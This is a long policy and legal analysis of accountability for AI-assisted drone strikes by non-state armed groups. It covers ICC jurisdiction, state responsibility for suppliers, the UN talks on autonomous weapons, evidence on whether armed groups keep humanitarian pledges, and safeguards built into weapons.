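A prosecutor could argue that the commander was virtually certain some civilians would die. The defence would reply that the crime is directing an attack against civilians, which is different from knowing that some will die by mistake. Artillery commanders have always known that over a long war some of their shells will hit the wrong house. The defence has the stronger argument when the errors are scattered and unpredictable. Its argument is weaker if the commander knew of a specific fault, such as a tendency to mistake pipes for weapons, and sent the drone to places where people carry pipes.

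### A missing crime and a review that binds states

In a variation of this case, the four men really are fighters, and the operator can see a crowded ward behind them. He attacks with a charge large enough to bring down the wall, knowing that it will probably kill a dozen patients. In a war between states, article 8(2)(b)(iv) would make this a crime if he knew that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. The Statute's list of war crimes for non-international conflicts has no equivalent.

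The attack would still violate customary law, and a national court may be able to punish it. Germany's code of crimes against international law covers disproportionate attacks in both international and civil wars, though only if the attacker was certain that the harm would be excessive. The Rome Statute's member states have added several crimes to the list for civil wars, including starvation of civilians in 2019, but not disproportionate attacks. A prosecutor in The Hague would therefore have to argue that the operator intended to attack the hospital itself, or that the attack was so indiscriminate that he was really aiming at civilians.

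Adding the crime would close that gap but would not change the original case, because the operator who mistook the generator crew for fighters foresaw no civilian deaths and so could not have known that they would be excessive.

Better testing might have prevented the mistake. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A review of the detector would cover what it mistakes for a weapon, how often, and in what conditions. An armed group has no duty to conduct such a review, but its duty to take precautions requires it to learn much of the same information.

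Ukraine told the UN experts that some states outside the Protocol have effective weapons review procedures while some members have none, according to the UN transcript. Ukraine also called weapons review an emerging standard of international law. A member state that develops a drone and gives it to a rebel ally should already have reviewed it, but Article 36 does not expressly require another review that considers the rebels' training, terrain and opponents.

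### Which court could act

The ICC can normally act if the crime took place on a member state's territory or the suspect is a national of one. A state that has not joined the Rome Statute can accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration, and the UN Security Council can refer a situation in any country to the court. The table is based on a hypothetical case in which an armed group killed the generator crew in each of the four countries.

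| Country | Relationship with the ICC | Could the court hear the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Mali | Member until June 2027 | Yes, if the strike came before then |
| Myanmar | Not a member; the court is investigating crimes committed partly in Bangladesh | Probably not, unless the strike helped to drive people over that border |
| Yemen | Signed in 2000, never ratified | Not on the basis of territory |
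| Haiti | Signed in 1999, never ratified | Not on the basis of territory |

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced in September 2025 that they were leaving the International Criminal Court (ICC), but withdrawal takes effect only a year after formal notice. Suspects can still face arrest long afterwards. In 2025, six years after leaving the court, the Philippines arrested its former president Rodrigo Duterte on an ICC warrant for alleged killings from when the country was still a member. The ICC has convicted two members of Ansar Dine, a Malian jihadist group, and has an outstanding warrant for Iyad Ag Ghaly, the leader of JNIM, over crimes in 2012 and 2013. To prosecute anyone for a strike in Mali after June 2027, the court would need a suspect from a member state, a new declaration by Mali or a referral by the Security Council, where Russia, which has its own men in the Malian war, holds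 a veto.

In 2021, Myanmar's National Unity Government lodged a declaration accepting the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction back to 2002. The declaration is valid only if that government can speak for the state, and the court had not acted on it by late 2025. The court has jurisdiction for its existing investigation because people driven out of Myanmar arrived in Bangladesh, which is a member. That reasoning might extend to an attack on Rohingya trying to cross the Naf River, if prosecutors could show that it was part of a wider campaign of deportation, but it would not cover an attack on a clinic in Sagaing.

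The Houthis are more exposed to ICC jurisdiction at sea than on land in Yemen, which has never joined the court. The Rome Statute treats a crime on board a ship like a crime on the territory of the state where the ship is registered. The *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C*, which the Houthis sank in July 2025, flew the flag of Liberia, a member since 2004, so the ICC has a plausible basis for jurisdiction over those attacks.

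In Haiti, nationality could matter in the same way. El Salvador, whose troops now also fly explosive drones there, is a member of the court, but the United States is not. The court could in principle try a Salvadoran soldier but not an American contractor doing the same work. A war crime also requires an armed conflict, and whether one exists in Haiti remains disputed.

Even if it had jurisdiction, the ICC might decline a case about four deaths. The Statute requires cases to be sufficiently grave, and the court gives priority to war crimes that form part of a plan, a policy or a large-scale pattern. In 2014 the prosecutor declined to investigate an Israeli raid on a flotilla bound for Gaza, in which ten people died, judging it not grave enough. The court would probably consider a strike on a single misidentified repair crew only as part of a case covering many incidents.

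National courts can take smaller cases. Under universal jurisdiction, a state may try certain international crimes regardless of where they happened or the suspect's nationality. In 2021 a Swiss court sentenced Alieu Kosiah, a former commander of a Liberian rebel faction, to twenty years in prison for war crimes committed in the 1990s. Sweden convicted Haisam Sakhanh on the same principle, and in February 2025 an Argentine court issued arrest warrants for Myanmar's military leaders. But a trial usually has to wait until the suspect travels or settles abroad, so a drone operator who stays in his own district is unlikely to face one. Some countries also require a lower level of intent than the ICC does, so the choice of court could decide the outcome.

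The group's own court could act much sooner. It would control the unit, the map and any surviving records, and it could punish carelessness that the Rome Statute does not criminalise. It could lawfully sentence someone only if it met the standard that the court in Sakhanh's case failed to meet, and few armed groups have a court that could. A group without such a court can still remove the commander, suspend the software and preserve the evidence for others. Bemba's appeal shows that these steps may also count in a leader's favour later. A trial by rebels probably would not stop the ICC from taking the case, because article 17 gives priority to investigations and prosecutions by states.

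### When a supplier or trainer state is responsible

If a foreign state had provided the drone, the clinic's staff might get more from that state than from the group. States are responsible for the acts of their own organs, including their armed forces. If a foreign officer had approved the attack over a video link, his state would be responsible for that decision, and nobody would have to show that it controlled the group. Ukraine would face the same question of responsibility if CNN is right that Ukrainian specialists directed a Malian rebel pilot by radio.

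Where the group acted alone, the injured side has to show that the state directed or controlled it. One of the two tests international courts have used is effective control, which the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, applied in its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels and had helped to choose their targets. The court did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' violations of IHL, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had directed or enforced those violations.

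The appeals judges in the Tadić case adopted a looser test in 1999. They held that overall control of an organised armed group is enough. The state must help organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, as well as pay for and equip it, but need not order each action. In 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia, the ICJ considered this reasoning but kept its own test for state responsibility. It allowed that overall control might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international.

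Suppose a state trains the group's operators, delivers drones with the detector installed and then leaves. It has neither overall control of the group nor effective control of the attack on the clinic, so it is not responsible for the killings on either basis. If its advisers stay to plan the campaign with the group's commanders, the state probably has overall control but not effective control. If the advisers instruct the operator to hit the men behind the clinic, the state also meets the stricter test of effective control.

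Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, prefers overall control for cases involving AI because opaque software and weaker chains of human decision make it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a particular violation. The problem of proof is real, but a claimant before the ICJ would still have to meet the court's own test. Software could also leave better evidence than a human adviser does. If the supplier's engineers set the list of objects that the drone marks as hostile and updated it remotely during the campaign, their messages might show closer involvement than a shipment of rifles could.

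Under the complicity rule in article 16 of the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state that knowingly assists another state's wrongful act can share responsibility for it. Zigane applies this rule to American support for Israel. The article does not mention help to armed groups, so a state can face more legal risk for arming a friendly army than for arming rebels who use the same drone in the same way.

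Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions partly fills that gap by requiring states to respect the Conventions and "ensure respect" for them in all circumstances. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ found that the United States had breached its duty not to encourage violations by producing a guerrilla warfare manual and passing it to the contras. The ICRC reads the article more broadly, as requiring states to do what they reasonably can to prevent violations by parties they influence. The United States, among others, rejects that reading. If the supplier in the invented case learned about the farmers and kept sending software updates without fixing the fault, it would be in breach on the ICRC's reading. A claimant would need to show encouragement, or something close to it, under the US reading.

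Arming rebels can also be unlawful towards the state they are fighting, whatever they do with the weapons. The ICJ held in 1986 that the United States had violated the ban on intervention and, in part, the ban on force by training and arming the contras. So to complain about foreign help to the Azawad front, Mali would need to prove the help but not any civilian deaths.

The ICJ can hear such complaints only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Zigane points out that other states can also act, because all states have a legal interest in the basic rules of IHL. They may take lawful measures such as suspending transfers of autonomous weapons and components, or restricting access to digital infrastructure that the weapons need. They have been reluctant to do so because of alliances and trade.

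### The experts' text on autonomous weapons

New rules could put some of these duties in writing. The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and a few others. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) met for thirty days over three years and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the summary that the group's chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gave to states a week later. The report describes what an autonomous weapon is and covers accountability. It requires control and human judgement, and it requires that people can understand a system's use and expected effects.

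GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from December, describes a system by its capability, as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. Before the experts adopted the report, the chairman recorded an understanding that only what the system is capable of doing matters, not its designer's purpose or its primary function (United Nations transcript of 4 September). This could decide whether the text covers the drone at the clinic. The drone is not covered if it can attack only after the operator approves. But if it also has an automatic mode that the operator left switched off, it appears to be covered, even though a person approved this attack.

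Some of the December draft's language applies to armed groups. The draft says that IHL governs weapons in civil wars too, and that states, "parties to armed conflict" and individuals remain responsible for their decisions because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. But most of its practical measures, such as legal reviews, testing, training and internal investigations, are for states.

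Under a supply clause in the same draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with IHL, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures. This clause seems to have later become paragraph 34. Ukraine asked whether it was meant to be as absolute as the bans on weapons of mass destruction. The chairman removed it on 3 September, the day before adoption. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, he explained that "shall" sounded like a treaty to some delegations, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Armenia said it would have liked the text to address the transfer of such systems and the risk of diversion.

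The final text therefore appears to contain nothing on how an armed group might acquire an autonomous weapon. The lost clause would have achieved less than its supporters may have hoped, because it covered only systems that cannot be used lawfully. It would not have covered the clinic drone, which a careful operator could lawfully use against an army lorry on an empty road. A rule aimed at armed groups would have to depend on who receives a weapon and how well they can control it.

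States also disagree about what they accepted. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations, and said that the experts' work should not become the basis of a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not reflect all the progress in the talks but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating such an instrument. The ICRC had taken a similar view of the draft.

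### The November conference and the General Assembly

The convention's Review Conference took up the report in November. It ended on the 21st without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Decisions need consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the states opposed to a mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing IHL covers these weapons. Instead, the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

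Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts have the new task of drafting an instrument, but the states with the most advanced military AI can still keep it voluntary or block it.

A binding protocol could apply to armed groups directly. A 2001 amendment extended the convention to civil wars in states that accept the change, and it binds "each party to the conflict" there. A new protocol may set a different scope, so its drafters will have to choose one. They will also have to decide whether to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want. Such a ban would make an automatic attack on the generator crew unlawful even if the software had identified them correctly. It would not cover an attack that a person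 had approved on a drone with no automatic mode.

The UN General Assembly is also discussing military AI. Its Resolution 80/58 led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, which were open to organisations as well as governments. Human Rights Watch's briefing for the exchanges focused on software that helps people decide whom to attack, rather than on autonomous weapons. It called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, and for states to disclose what part AI plays in their militaries' use of force. The exchanges were not treaty negotiations. The recommendations are addressed to states, so a moratorium would bind an armed group only if the group adopted it too.

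The UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, listed their spread to non-state actors among its concerns but did not call on states to prevent it. The Security Council went much further with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in 2004, when Resolution 1540 obliged every state to adopt laws and controls to keep these weapons from non-state actors. A similar rule for AI-guided drones would be far harder to write, because object-detection software is free to download and the drones are sold for photography.

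## Whether pledges predict conduct, and whether they should earn access to technology

The Geneva talks produce duties mainly for states. An armed group that wants outsiders to trust it with a drone or an AI system can offer only its record and its promises. The best evidence on whether armed groups keep such promises comes from anti-personnel mines, a much older weapon. Groups have been able to sign Geneva Call's Deed of Commitment against these mines since 2000, long enough for researchers to compare their promises with their conduct.

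### How Geneva Call checks the landmine deed

A group that signs the deed promises not to use, make, store or transfer the mines, agrees to destroy its stocks, and consents in advance to inspection. Bongard and Somer (2011), who both worked for Geneva Call, describe the system in *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms*. The system relies on the group's own reports, information from outsiders such as journalists and mine-clearance organisations, and field visits. Geneva Call can send a mission on its own authority, whereas the mine-ban treaty for states requires a majority vote before a compulsory fact-finding mission, and its members had never sent one.

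By February 2012, 41 groups had signed and 38 had reported on their progress. Signatories had destroyed more than 20,000 stockpiled mines. Geneva Call had visited 29 of the groups. Of the other twelve, seven had dissolved soon after signing, and governments had blocked access to five. Geneva Call had questioned six signatories about suspected breaches. All six replied, four of them after an internal investigation.

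In November 2006 UN monitors reported that the authorities in Puntland, a self-governing region of Somalia, had received 180 anti-personnel mines from Ethiopia. Puntland denied it, and in July 2007 it let Geneva Call inspect weapons stores in several military camps. The inspectors found 48 mines that Puntland had declared years earlier, and no new ones. A British organisation destroyed the 48 a year later. The inspection is good evidence that Puntland cooperated, but it doesn't rule out the reported delivery, because the mines could have been moved in the eight months before the inspectors arrived.

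The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, in the southern Philippines, admitted in 2002 to using bombs that a fighter set off by pulling a string, which it thought the deed allowed. Geneva Call disagreed because a victim could trip some of the strings, and the front agreed to stop using them. New allegations followed in August 2008, but the government did not consider the area safe enough for a mission until late 2009. The mission concluded that banned mines had been used in two incidents and probably in a third. It thought forces associated with the front were probably involved in one of these incidents, but could not prove it.

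The only penalty in the deed is publicity. Bongard and Somer call the overall record good, with conclusive evidence of a violation in only one case. This does not prove compliance, because inspectors could identify a device much more easily than they could establish who had laid it. Drone wreckage presents the same difficulty, especially where several groups buy the same commercial model.

Most other pledges get even less checking. Geneva Call's *Their Words*, a public directory of armed groups' commitments, warns that a group may never have put a listed document into practice, and that Geneva Call monitors only its own deeds.

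Later reports contain some encouraging cases. Geneva Call's *Individual Self Reflection 2020* (2020) describes a signatory that investigated reports of child recruitment and returned some of the children. According to Geneva Call's *Annual Report 2025*, a member of an armed group in Myanmar said the group had stopped executing captured fighters, and a separatist group in southern Thailand said it had tightened its age checks on recruits. Both accounts are self-reported, though an outside evaluation also found changes in practice in Myanmar.

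### Would the signatories have complied anyway?

The Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army had already stopped using landmines when it signed the deed in 2001. If most signatories were like that, the deed would help identify restrained groups but wouldn't change their conduct.

Konaev and Fazal (2018), in *Can International Humanitarian Law Restrain Armed Groups?*, found that strong secessionist groups were the most likely to sign, and almost 60 per cent more likely than weak ones. Strong secessionists want recognition from other states and can do without a cheap weapon. A group may also refuse to sign for reasons other than bad faith. The Free Aceh Movement in Indonesia declined because the government would not admit inspectors, and the movement feared it would be unable to disprove false accusations.

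*International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, by Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, tests this selection problem most directly, using data up to 2009 from countries where Geneva Call was active. A simple comparison showed no difference in mine use between groups that had signed the deed and groups that had not. The researchers then estimated three linked equations, for whether the government joined the mine-ban treaty, whether the group signed the deed, and whether the group used mines, which allowed for unmeasured factors that influence both signing and mine use. In these estimates, the deed significantly reduced mine use.

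Simply comparing signatories with other groups can hide the effect of signing. Suppose that groups inclined to sign would otherwise use mines in 60 years out of every 100, and other groups in 30. If signing halves the signatories' rate, both kinds of group use mines in 30 years out of 100, and the deed appears to have no effect.

The estimates similarly suggest that whatever unmeasured factors made a group more likely to sign also made it more likely to use mines, perhaps because Geneva Call concentrated on groups that were using them. Selection therefore seems to have made the deed look less effective than it was, rather than more effective as sceptics suspect. The reverse was true for governments, where the treaty's apparent effect disappeared once the same method accounted for which ones had joined.

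This is the best statistical evidence that a pledge can change conduct, but it depends on 266 observations and on assumptions about how the three decisions are connected. The estimated link between signing and prior inclination is only weakly significant. Seventeen of the 41 signatories in the data were in Somalia, but the main findings mostly held when Gleditsch and colleagues excluded it.

Their theoretical model also suggests why the result may not carry over to drones. A group that has signed keeps its promise if

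expected cost of being caught > military cost of complying

Anti-personnel mines are useful to a weak group, but a strong one has substitutes. Drones are now among the most effective weapons many groups have, so keeping a promise to give them up would put a group at a serious military disadvantage. A promise not to fly explosives over a clinic would limit a group far less, so it is more likely to be kept.

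### Groups that want recognition

Jo (2015) argues in *Compliant Rebels* that the groups that obey the law are those that seek legitimacy. Such groups have a political programme, close ties to a population, or foreign sponsors who care about human rights. She examined three kinds of behaviour by rebel groups active between 1989 and 2009: killing civilians, using child soldiers, and letting the ICRC visit detainees.

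One of her examples of restraint is the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front in El Salvador, which signed a human rights agreement with the government in 1990. It also kidnapped and killed government sympathisers, but the UN's truth commission attributed the vast majority of abuses to the army. Sierra Leone's Revolutionary United Front, which massacred thousands of people in Freetown in January 1999, is at the other extreme.

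The data on ICRC access to rebel detention centres have important gaps. Jo writes that 30 per cent of rebel groups had opened their detention centres to the ICRC, but her note gives 47 groups out of 251, which is 19 per cent. She also acknowledges, in a passage quoted in a review of her book, *Compliant Rebels* (2017), that some groups rarely detain anyone because they kill instead. A group with no prisoners to visit may therefore be restrained, or it may be killing people rather than detaining them.

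Jo and her co-authors later studied the UN's action plans against child soldiering from 2000 to 2015 and found that the rebel groups most likely to sign were those that had become more moderate after holding territory or taking part in peace talks. A signature may therefore be a sign that a group has already begun to change, which could help predict its conduct even if signing itself changes nothing.

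The ICRC's *Roots of Restraint in War* (2018) uses case studies to examine how state armies and armed groups work internally. It found that teaching the law works better when fighters also come to see the law's limits as part of who they are, and that informal norms among comrades can be as strong as orders. In a centralised group, leaders can spread those norms through training and discipline. In loose alliances and village militias, elders, religious leaders or local commanders may matter more than whoever signs a document. Geneva Call met this problem in South Sudan, where defections weakened senior leaders' promises, so it switched to training mid-level commanders.

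An investigator assessing a drone unit should look at how pilots respond to one another's footage as well as at the group's written rules. A unit that celebrates videos of strikes on wounded men teaches its recruits that such strikes are acceptable, even if its spokesman has signed a pledge to obey the law.

The Azawad front hopes for recognition, so it fits Jo's profile of a group likely to comply. Geneva Academy's *From Words to Deeds* (2021) found that its predecessor, the MNLA, took corrective action after public reports of abuses in the first months of the 2012 conflict. Local norms, experienced commanders and human rights officers within the movement also encouraged it to respect IHL. Some of the same people are now in the front, so this history is a reason to press it publicly about Tabrichat.

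### What the Rapid Support Forces signed, and what they did

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) grew out of the Janjaweed militias that Sudan's government used in Darfur in the 2000s. They were a state paramilitary force until April 2023, when they went to war with the army. On 11 May 2023 both sides signed the Jeddah Declaration, which Saudi Arabia and the United States had brokered.

The declaration is more detailed than most pledges by armed groups. The two sides promised to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate attacks, let civilians leave besieged areas, and keep out of hospitals and water and electricity installations. They also promised to protect the wounded, treat detainees humanely and not recruit children. The declaration did not provide for inspections. A short ceasefire agreement nine days later set up a monitoring committee with Saudi and American members,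 but the talks broke down within two weeks.

By mid-June the RSF and allied militias were killing Masalit people in El Geneina, in West Darfur. A UN panel of experts later cited an estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 dead in the city that year. The army also broke its promises, and UN investigators have found that both sides committed war crimes.

The RSF's drones gave it a reach it had lacked at the start of the war. In January 2025 a drone strike on the Saudi hospital in El Fasher, the last city in Darfur that the army held, killed about 70 people, and local officials blamed the RSF. In May drones hit fuel depots, the airport and a power station in Port Sudan, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest RSF positions. In September another strike killed more than 70 people at a mosque in El Fasher. The hospital and the power station belonged to categories named in the Jeddah Declaration. Such strikes,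 like those by the Houthis' long-range drones, do not require AI.

Outside suppliers seem to have made much of this possible. Yale University researchers identified long-range drones, apparently of Chinese design, in satellite images of Nyala airport, which the RSF controls. In January 2024 the UN panel said there were credible allegations that the United Arab Emirates was sending weapons to the RSF through Chad. Amnesty International concluded in May 2025 that the Emirates had almost certainly re-exported Chinese guided bombs and howitzers found in Sudan. The Emirates denies arming the RSF. Sudan brought a case at the International Court of Justice accusing it of complicity in genocide, but in May 2025 the court removed the case from its list for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the accusation.

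The RSF besieged El Fasher for about eighteen months, despite a Security Council demand in June 2024 that it stop, and took the city on 26 October 2025. The UN human rights office later documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days of the final offensive, including killings of people trying to flee. In February 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission for Sudan found that the RSF's campaign against the Zaghawa and Fur communities there bore the hallmarks of genocide. The RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, acknowledged "violations" and announced an inquiry, and the RSF arrested one fighter who had appeared in execution videos.

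This record is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Jo's argument, because the RSF did seek recognition. Its leader toured African capitals, and in 2025 it set up a rival government. But it had little reason to seek the approval of the people in El Fasher, whom its fighters treated as enemies, and if the reports of foreign supply are right, its sponsor's help did not depend on how it behaved. In Jo's account, both conditions make abuse more likely. Her study also excludes paramilitary groups, and the RSF began as one.

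The RSF case shows that a detailed signed promise, on its own, is poor evidence of how a force will behave when it takes a city. It does not refute the finding about landmines, because groups that sign the deed accept inspections and give up one identifiable weapon. The RSF signed a broad text a month into a war, under pressure from mediators, and nobody could inspect its units.

### Who should get access, and to what

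States could deny advanced systems to every non-state group, however well it behaves. The best argument for this is that a weapon can outlast the organisation that promised to use it lawfully. By February 2012, 19 of the 41 signatories of the landmine deed were no longer active. In Syria, the factions with which Geneva Call had mainly worked in the north-west dissolved in January 2025, which voided their deeds and would have left any drone fleet in someone else's hands. A uniform ban also spares officials from deciding which rebels are trustworthy, a judgement that alliances and prejudice easily distort.

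Governments have been unwilling to accept a ban on transfers to non-state groups. At a UN conference on small arms in 2001, the United States blocked a proposal for one because it wanted to remain free to arm some of these groups. A ban would leave an abusive army with technology that its opponents lack, as happened in Myanmar. It would not stop groups from getting commercial quadcopters and free detection software. The case for a ban is strongest for the few systems that groups cannot get elsewhere, such as long-range weapons that select their own targets.

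Humanitarian organisations focus on the weapons that armed groups already have. They argue that somebody has to talk to the drone pilots, and that most groups will listen. Bamber-Zryd reports that contact was impossible with only 2 per cent of the groups on the ICRC's list because of the group's own reluctance, compared with 13 per cent because of security conditions and 9 per cent because of state restrictions. Geneva Call has already helped Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces write guidance on lawful drone operations, which reached an estimated 8,950 people in 2025. Although that guidance was written for state troops, rebel pilots need much the same advice.

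Training pilots may simply help them hit more of what they aim at. Trainers can keep that risk low by teaching skills such as recognising a wounded soldier, and not how to fly more accurately. The *Holder* judgment shows that American law may forbid even this limited training for a listed group. Colombia also bars Geneva Call from dealing with armed groups directly, and states in the Sahel increasingly treat such contact as a crime.

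A government that already supports an armed group has more influence over it than a humanitarian trainer does, because it can withhold the next delivery if the group breaks its promises. The United States tried versions of this in Syria, where rebels who received American anti-tank missiles reportedly had to film each launch and return the empty tubes before they got more. That let the supplier count missiles, but it did not necessarily show who had been hit.

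A separate Pentagon programme required vetting for commitment to human rights. In September 2015 a unit it had trained gave six pick-up trucks and some of its ammunition to a suspected intermediary for al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, apparently in exchange for safe passage. The unit may have been sincere in its commitments but too weak to keep them.

Conditions on access work best for things that run out or that the supplier can withdraw, such as ammunition, spare parts, training and satellite service, and work badly for software and designs, which a group needs to receive only once. The supplier must also be willing to cut the group off. A sponsor that wants its ally to win may overlook a massacre, and a group with a second sponsor can ignore the first one's conditions.

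The RSF is the best example for people who regard pledges as cover for abuse. It gave up nothing by signing, and gained a place beside the army at an international negotiation and a text for its spokesmen to quote. These critics worry that rewarding pledges with technology would teach other groups to do the same. This is a strong argument against rewarding signatures, but a weaker one against rewarding conduct that outsiders have checked over several years, because a group would have to behave well to receive anything. Refusing all pledges would also mean losing the inspections that came with the landmine deed.

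### Limits that would have to survive capture

A supplier could try to build limits into the weapon instead of relying on promises. Such safeguards should be judged by whether they still work when the drone changes hands or somebody copies it.

| Built-in limit | If another group captures the drone | If somebody copies the design or software |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorised users can start it | Helps unless the captors also have a cooperative user | The copy need not include the limit |
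| It works only in a set area | Prevents use elsewhere, but not attacks on civilians inside the area | The copy need not include the limit |
| It stops working unless the supplier renews it | Limits misuse to the time remaining | The copy need not include the limit |
| The supplier can switch it off remotely | Works only while the drone can receive the signal | The supplier has no connection to the copy |
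| An operator must approve each attack | The captors become the operators | The copy can leave out the approval step |

Expiry is the most useful of these limits after a weapon is captured because it works even if the supplier does not notice the loss. Remote shutdown is least dependable for the drones that cause most concern, which are built to keep flying when they lose their link. None of the limits does much to prevent copying. They make sense for a complex weapon that only a few factories can produce, but hardly any sense for a quadcopter assembled in a workshop.

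A lock also gives the supplier power over its ally's operations, which the ally may resent. It does not control whether an authorised user aims at a lorry or a market, so somebody still has to examine the strikes even when the locks work.

### What a pledge on drones would have to contain

No pledge by the groups in Mali, Myanmar, Yemen or Sudan is known to mention drones or AI. Geneva Call obtained fifteen commitments in 2025, and the priority subjects it lists for them include famine, humanitarian access and the environment, but not drones or AI. Geneva Call says it will have to address autonomous weapons and AI as warfare changes.

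The landmine deed may already cover some drones unintentionally. It prohibits any device that explodes because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Those words do not cover a drone that a pilot steers into a target, but they seem to cover one that lands beside a path and detonates when somebody walks past. The argument over string-pulled bombs in the Philippines suggests that signatories and inspectors should settle such questions before anyone uses the weapon.

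A pledge written for drones would need promises that an inspector could compare with records.

| Promise | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|
| One named commander answers for all drone units, including in joint operations | Written orders, and agreements with allies |
| A person approves every attack, and no software attacks people on its own | Software settings, and video from each flight |
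| Pilots do not strike people who are wounded or surrendering | Full recordings, including what follows the first strike |
| Pilots keep armed drones away from listed clinics, schools and markets | Flight records against a shared map |
| The group tests recognition software locally before using it | Test pictures, and the number of civilians labelled as fighters |
| The group does not pass drones or software to others, and hands them over if it dissolves | Serial numbers, stock counts and spare parts |
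| The group investigates civilian deaths within a fixed time | The unit, the finding and any punishment |

A drone pledge should copy the landmine deed by requiring groups to consent to inspections when they sign, so that they cannot refuse after a strike goes wrong. Governments would also have to let the inspectors in. Drone video would be far better evidence than anything the landmine inspectors had, but it reveals where pilots work and how they fly, so no group will hand it over during a battle. The group could deposit recordings with a neutral organisation, which would open them after an agreed delay or when someone reported civilian deaths.

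A group could still destroy the recordings that incriminate it. To make that harder, inspectors could count the drones in store at each visit and ask for a recording or a loss report for every one that is gone. If thirty drones have left the store and the group can produce records for only twenty-two, the eight missing records should count as a breach of the pledge, even without proof of what those drones hit.
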